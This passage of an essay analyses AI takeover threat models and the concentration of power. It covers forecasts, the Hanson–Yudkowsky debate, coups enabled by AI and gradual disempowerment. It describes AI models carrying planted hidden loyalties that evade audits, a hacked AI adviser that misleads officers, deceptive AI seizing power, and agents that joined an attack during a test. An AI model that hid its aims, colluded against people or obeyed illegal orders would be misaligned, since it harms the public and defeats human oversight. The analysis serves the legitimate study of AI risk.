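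All the contributors to that update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This large revision depends heavily on one estimate for one company, although METR had much better access than anyone before.

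Ege Erdil expects superhuman AI to arrive later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The forecasters disagree mainly about how long an intelligence explosion can keep accelerating before a bottleneck slows it. Their forecasts are much less informative about whether one company's AI would leave the others behind.

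### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the company that keeps its tools

Robin Hanson, an economist, debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. He estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Another change as large as the last two could make it double every few weeks or months. But he expected the gains to spread across an economy in which many firms and AI systems traded tools and ideas, as had happened after earlier changes. Britain industrialised first and profited greatly, but other countries copied its methods within decades.

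Yudkowsky thought a single project might pull ahead so quickly that trade with the rest of the world would stop mattering to it. He compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. For most of the construction, any chain reaction died out. Near the end, each neutron began to produce slightly more than one successor on average (about 1.0006), and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The growth model has a similar threshold at *r* = 1. One developer might cross it while competitors with only slightly worse systems were still below.

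Hanson replied by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It plans to use them only on its own products, improve faster than everyone else, and eventually take over most of the world economy. Hanson thought sensible investors would laugh, because a toolmaker depends on thousands of things that other people make, and UberTool would have to improve all of them faster than the rest of the world could.

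He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had nearly tried it. In the 1960s, Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on screen in 1968. These inventions were important, but Engelbart didn't get far ahead of the rest of the computer industry. Other companies copied the ideas and made most of the money.

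Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document faster, but it doesn't improve the brain that thinks of the next invention. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would be improving the mind that does the inventing.

The dispute about lone minds and societies also applies to AI projects. Hanson thought of an advanced project much as Grace thinks of Bob, who can do a great deal because many other people supply him with knowledge and goods. He thought intelligence consists largely of useful content, far more of it than any project could produce alone. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds would matter more. He expected the next improvement in minds to resemble the one that separated humans from chimpanzees.

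The evidence since 2008 favours Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Language models learned most of what they know from text that billions of people wrote, and developers have repeatedly copied one another's methods, as Hanson would expect. If nostalgebraist is right about the two speedups, OpenAI's move to reasoning models gave it a lead that Anthropic later overcame by the same means. But a few general methods have also produced systems that can write code, diagnose patients and prove theorems, with no separate industry supplying the content for each, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture.

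AI developers have also become rather like UberTool, since they use their best models to build the next ones. Unlike UberTool, they also sell access to those models, partly because they need the revenue to pay for expensive chips. A developer that could get the money elsewhere would have less reason to sell access to its best system.

### Humans advised by the second-best AI

As a practical test of the fifth premise, Lee argues in Understanding AI that we should ask whether the best AI will be much smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI", rather than humans alone. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and competitors to release similar systems within a few months.

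Chess gives some idea of how much a good adviser can help. The world's best player would score almost nothing against the best engines. By the Elo formula, someone who relayed the moves of an engine rated 100 points below the opposing engine would score 0.36 points per game on average. They would still lose more games than they won, but they would do much better than the best player could alone.

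How much a lead is worth depends on how fast everyone is moving. If capability, measured in some useful unit, grows by a factor of *g* each year, a lead of *t* years is worth a factor of *g*^*t*:

| Lead | Triples each year | Grows tenfold | Grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

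Defenders of the takeover argument are right that an intelligence explosion would make a lead of a few months far more valuable, even if the follower stayed just as many months behind. A gap that hardly matters in 2026 could matter a great deal if progress became a hundred times faster.

But these factors don't measure power. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that the best models with openly available weights were about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they could complete. This implied that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long, or about twelve hours compared with seven. The difference matters to somebody with a ten-hour task, but it would be meaningless to say that the owner of the better model was 1.74 times as powerful.

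At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity. If its software were 5.6 times as efficient as anyone else's, and the whole gain went into running more copies per chip, it could run about two-thirds as many copies as all other chip owners combined. With a 32-fold advantage, it could run about four times as many. So a three-month lead during very rapid growth would not be enough to outnumber everyone else, but a six-month lead would. The calculation assumes that the others all cooperate and that the leader's copies are individually no cleverer than theirs. Both assumptions understate the leader's advantage.

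Actual leads depend on which models and tests one compares. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

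Epoch AI found an average gap of four months during 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figures may be more accurate. Open models matter here because people can run them on their own computers, where the leading company can't switch them off. Lee's second-best AI would more likely be another company's closed model, which may trail the leader by less.

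These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, as Raschka acknowledges. If a company has used a better model internally for four months, its real lead over Kimi is about seven months, not three. An AI that wanted to take over would presumably act from inside a company, before outsiders could use anything similar. But competitors also have unreleased models, so the gap between two leading companies may be much smaller than the gap between either of them and the public.

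Even an equally capable AI may not be enough to protect the defenders if attacking is easier than defending. An AI could release a virus in several cities at once. The defenders' AI might design a vaccine the same afternoon, but factories would still have to produce billions of doses, and people would have to deliver them. Defenders do better where they can prepare. For example, they can find and repair weaknesses in software before an attack, provided they have had a good enough AI for long enough.

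A more serious objection is that the defenders' AI might not be on their side. Lee says people can usually change a model's behaviour with instructions or further training, so if one copy rebels, they can use other copies against it. This works only if people can tell whether the change succeeded. A model that had learned to hide its aims would appear to accept its new role. Most of the agents already active on the Hugging Face message board joined the attack when others asked for help, although they recognised that it was wrong.

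Using AI from several developers should help, but shared flaws would limit the benefit. Suppose people rely on five systems, each of which has a 20% chance of being untrustworthy. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five are untrustworthy is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. But developers train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods. If there is a 10% chance that those methods make every system untrustworthy through the same flaw, the chance that all five are untrustworthy is at least one in ten.

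Even if the systems share no flaw, the defenders' AI might side with the attacker if the attacker can offer it a better deal than humans can. Rival AIs might limit one another's power and still agree to exclude people. At the Battle of Plassey, Mir Jafar's troops were supposed to fight the East India Company, but they stood aside.

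## Who gains power if no single AI is godlike

Any ruler can be deserted, as the ruler of Bengal was at Plassey. A president who wants to arrest the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests and clerks to draw up the lists, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

Even if the critics are right that no single mind could overpower humanity, AI could still change who holds power, because it could do the work of the people rulers depend on.

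### Rulers need people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. This dependence spreads power through society, whether or not the ruler wants it to.

Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. But the public was so angry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned within ten months. If software had handled dismissals, Cox would still have lost his job, but there would have been no resignations to alarm the public.

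The stronger the evidence that power comes from organisations, the more it matters who commands one whose members can't refuse orders. Grace's Bob benefits from the work of billions of people, but he can give orders to hardly any of them. Somebody who controlled ten million obedient digital workers would command an organisation without having to persuade its members. That person would also escape the restraints on corporations, such as employees who leak documents or go on strike.

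### A coup with few accomplices

Davidson and his co-authors ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, senior officers and the leaders of AI companies. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They also assume that by 2030 the largest AI company would have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100 chips, about six times the world's total at the end of 2025. That would be enough to run between a million and ten billion copies of the AI, depending on how much computing each copy needs.

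The simplest way to stage a coup is through the ordinary chain of command. An army that fears war might rush to buy robots. Its engineers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. If the president later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. An AI adviser might also help him find a legal argument that the robots accept but no human officer would have taken seriously.

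The head of an AI company would need more time. The boss could replace the company's researchers with AI systems that follow the boss's instructions, then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would pass the loyalty on to the successor it helped build. Several generations later, the defence ministry might buy robots designed by one of these models. The robots would pass every test and behave as expected until the boss ordered otherwise.

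Davidson and colleagues also describe coups by people who have much better AI than everyone else. A group with superior hacking tools might find a flaw that most military robots share, then disable some robots and take over the rest. A company with enough automated factories might build an army of small drones before the government could finish an antitrust case against it. Unlike the president with badly designed robots, both would need a large lead over their rivals.

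A leader could also dismantle democracy without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax office with a hundred spare auditors can harass a hundred of the president's critics. With a hundred thousand AI auditors, it could examine every critic's last ten tax returns and find something wrong with many of them.

### Six hours in Seoul

A recent attempt in an established democracy shows how much depends on the people who receive the orders. Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and banned political activity. Under the constitution, a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members can end martial law, so he needed to stop them from voting. Police blocked the gates, and soldiers arrived by helicopter. Members climbed over the fence while their staff piled furniture against the doors. At about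 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about three and a half hours later.

The soldiers were armed and could have prevented the vote, but many did not hurry. An officer at the command that guards the capital had delayed the helicopters' permission to enter restricted airspace. A colonel told reinforcements to wait instead of crossing the bridge to the Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The commander did not do so, and Yoon denied giving the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly.

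Suppose AI systems had done these jobs and put the president's orders first. The helicopters would have been cleared at once, the reinforcements would have crossed the bridge, and the machines at the doors would have carried out their orders without hesitation. The Assembly would probably never have gathered the 151 votes it needed.

But even with robot soldiers, Yoon would have needed people to run the ports and hospitals the next day. South Korea's second-largest union federation called a general strike within hours, so he might have lost power within weeks even if the takeover had succeeded at first. Davidson and colleagues think strikes could fail too, but only once AI can replace the strikers, which requires far more automation than replacing a few battalions.

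Filling key posts with copies of one AI system can make a plot more likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs twenty officers, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI system fill all twenty posts, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the same 90% chance of obedience gives the plot about a 90% chance of success.

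The calculation can also favour democracy. If the system has only a 1% chance of obeying an illegal order, the plot succeeds once in a hundred attempts, which makes the machines a better safeguard than the officers. The danger therefore comes less from automation itself than from how designers decide whether the system will obey illegal orders, a decision armies now leave partly to thousands of individual soldiers' consciences. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse such orders and to come from several independent companies, so that a single flaw or hidden loyalty can't affect the whole force.

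Human officers watch one another, so they don't really decide independently. Davidson and colleagues cite coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten in Ghana in 1981. These small groups could succeed because the rest of the army stood aside, though in Gabon the success lasted only about two days, until French paratroopers restored the president. Plotters need few active helpers, but they need many other people to do nothing, and AI could help with that too. In one of the paper's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

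None of this requires a near-omnipotent AI. Nor does the AI have to be able to win from a weak start, because a president or the head of an AI company already has authority, money and access. The plans that rely on hacking or secret weapons need AI that is better than the best humans, at least in those fields. The automated version of the Seoul coup depends only on the weakest of the four claims, that there will be large numbers of competent machines, and on those machines being obedient and some of them having bodies.

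### How hard would it be?

The need for physical work is a real obstacle to a plotter relying on AI. A language model can't clear a barricade, and Davidson and colleagues accept that robots need significant technological progress before they can match people at physical work. They cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but cheaper robots would help a plotter only if they could do the job.

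Plotters also have to trust their AI. If its aims differ from theirs, it may help them seize power and then keep it for itself. Davidson and colleagues think a coup by people with a deceptive AI could succeed temporarily before the AI takes over. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but someone whose AI had always seemed loyal might give it little thought.

Hidden loyalties would be hard to create in a company where hundreds of engineers work on each model and could notice. That protection weakens as AI takes over the engineering. Auditors can look for hidden aims, but an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which the coup paper cites, suggests their success depends on how much access they have. Auditors who could study a model's training data found the aim its makers had planted, while a team that could only question the model did not. A company with something to hide would presumably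 limit auditors to questioning the model.

Davidson and colleagues hope contracts can serve as a partial safeguard, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested this idea. Anthropic's contract stopped the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But a government can switch to another company, so contracts prevent a use only if every supplier capable of the job refuses to allow it.

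The paper gives no overall probability of a coup and no estimate of how many leaders would attempt one. Some potential coup leaders might never think of seizing power unless they found that they easily could. The paper presents this as grounds for optimism, because removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could get round every rule.

### Losing influence without a coup

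People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments now serve human needs fairly well. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a practical reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders don't care about them.

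If AI does the work, that practical reason weakens. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies loses less when its citizens are poor or angry. Firms that insist on human managers may lose business to firms that don't, so each has a reason to hand more management to AI, even if they would all prefer to stop. People's loss of economic influence also spreads to politics, because a company that has grown rich with few employees can lobby for laws that make it richer. Kulveit and his co-authors think this process could continue until people can no longer get what they need or affect what happens to them.

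A loss of influence can be relative or absolute, and people might not object to the first in time to prevent the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, while the workers' share falls to 10%. They now receive 100 units, so they are richer than before despite their smaller share. If their share then falls to 3%, they receive 30 units, half their original income. By then the owners of the machines receive 970 units, and the workers have lost most of their means of doing anything about it.

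Some oil-rich countries already show a milder form of the problem. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its taxpayers and often listens to them less. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of the proceeds. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. Norway is an incomplete test, though, because its government still needed Norwegian teachers, soldiers and engineers.

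This scenario doesn't require anyone to plot or any AI to seek power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* emphasises that it could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against people. The scenario's early stages need only many cheap AI systems of about human ability. Its final stage needs AI that comes closer to outperforming people at everything, including physical work, because people who still do some essential job better or more cheaply than machines can withhold their work.

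Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow the decline. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster while their members look on. In reality, people form unions and parties, and governments ban things. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. People who believe AI is about to make them powerless may likewise act well before it does. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expected approach of superintelligence a "social singularity", and thinks some of the most consequential disruptions could come from it as well as from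 the technology itself.

Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but he doesn't argue that opposition would succeed. It might lead to sensible laws or to violent conflict, and the outcome might differ between countries. His argument also depends on timing. Factory workers in the nineteenth century could stop production by staying at home, but people whom no employer needs would not have that power. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when most people are probably still getting richer and have the least reason to resist.

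### Many ordinary AIs that act together

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers AI systems that drive cars, trade shares and operate military drones. These systems could eventually outnumber people, who would have put them in these roles voluntarily. No single system would have to excel at everything, since one good at finance could work with another good at hacking. If the systems could coordinate, they might be able to take more power than people had given them.

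For AI systems to conspire against people, some would first have to pursue goals of their own and find that money or access helped them do so. Systems with different goals would then have to conclude that they would do better by working together than by working for people. Bales thinks this depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, what people can offer them, and whether they can make agreements with one another more reliably than with people. A system that wants more computing power may get it more safely by doing excellent work for its owner than by joining a conspiracy that any member could betray.

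The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they had the same developer, OpenAI, which had put them all in the same test. Their cooperation is weaker evidence about whether a bank's trading system and a rival company's delivery robots would work together.

Grace gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would try to take over the world. Doing so makes sense only for a system that cares a great deal about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time getting rich to pay for better chess training. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable or direct traffic well. They plan as a good manager would and never consider controlling everything, because nobody designed them to. Even thoroughly selfish people usually obey the law because it is in their interest, and she thinks the same incentives could restrain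 AI systems whose values differ somewhat from ours.

Short-term goals don't offer complete protection, however. The Hugging Face agents were only trying to do well on a test, which gave them no reason to go on to seize power, but they still committed a serious crime along the way.

What people would lose also depends on how much power the AIs gained. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate control over what people do, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. He uses "disenfranchisement" for a world in which humans have no influence over the direction of civilisation. AI systems that ran a country's payments could perhaps force its government to make concessions. Depriving everybody of food, or of any say in the future, would take much more power. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require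 extremely powerful AI, and he thinks the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't have an insatiable appetite for power.

This kind of takeover requires many widely deployed AI systems to coordinate. They wouldn't need to be omnipotent or find a brilliant way to escape from a server, because they would already hold useful positions. Not every system would have to surpass people at every task, either. Coordination is the weakest part of this scenario, since more varied systems are likely to share fewer goals.

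### Would power stay spread out?

Grace also describes a world in which all this goes fairly well. AI systems do impressive work, many buyers use it, and the proceeds go to the systems' human owners. No system has a private fortune or technology that others lack. Advantages tend to cancel out, so "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys", and the courts convict about as many people as before. She adds that if nothing else changes, the systems might still take power in the long run as they become more capable.

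Competition would make a tyrant's work much harder. If several companies sell similar systems, a president who uses AI lawyers to find loopholes in the constitution will face opponents who use AI lawyers to close them. But access to the same systems doesn't make people equally powerful. A government that can pay for a million AI lawyers has a large advantage over an opposition party that can pay for a thousand, even if every one is equally good.

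Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policies meant to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands could themselves concentrate power. Licences and other restrictions leave fewer companies with advanced systems, and everyone else depends on them. Davidson and colleagues share much of this concern and recommend giving many people access to AI that is good at planning and general intellectual work. They also oppose merging all advanced development into a single government project unless other dangers make that necessary. They would still restrict AI that can design weapons or break into computers, and would release the hacking systems more widely only after using them to repair important networks.

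The dispute about godlike AI therefore affects policy. People who think one badly designed system could overpower everyone will want few developers, under close supervision, while those who think no system could do this, but that a president with a monopoly on AI might, will want many developers. Each policy increases the danger that the other is meant to reduce, so people who take both dangers seriously face a hard choice.

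Markets may not keep power dispersed on their own. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, describes a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the economy. Afraid of falling behind a rival, governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also finance the companies and protect their secrets, until the industry and the security services are hard to tell apart. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies then buy up power stations, chip makers and the businesses that use their products, creating what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

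Part of this process is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm replaces its accountants with an AI service and saves $10 million a year. Once the accountants have gone and the firm has rebuilt its procedures around the service, the supplier can raise its annual price by almost $10 million, and the firm will still pay. A supplier could also threaten to cut off a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The threat doesn't work if the customer can quickly switch to another supplier.

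Carvalho wrote his essay in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had apparently cost little to train. He acknowledges that if human-level AI is cheap, the leading developers will lose much of their market power. Even then, a few companies that build popular services on top of the models might dominate, as Google and Facebook came to dominate the internet without owning its cables. Since he wrote, openly available models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, which makes a permanent monopoly on the models look less likely. A monopoly on computing power is still possible, because running ten million digital workers would take a huge number of chips even if the software were free.

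Carvalho's more troubling argument applies even without a monopoly. He says European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes, and because they needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots can run the factories and put down riots, elites will lose both reasons, and he thinks they may begin to undo the reforms, perhaps starting with public education. He calls this a tail risk, a very bad outcome that he doesn't consider the most likely.

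Fierce competition among a thousand AI companies could prevent any owner from dominating the others. That would spread power among the owners, but it would do much less for people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs.

Such people would still have votes. Carvalho wants to protect their influence by choosing some legislators by lot, which would make it harder for wealthy interests to buy a majority, and by using competition law to limit how much of the economy one company can control. He also wants other advanced countries to build their own AI so they don't depend on American suppliers. A legislature that represents everyone could tax the owners and share out the money, but only if the people or machines that collect the taxes and guard the building obey the legislature.
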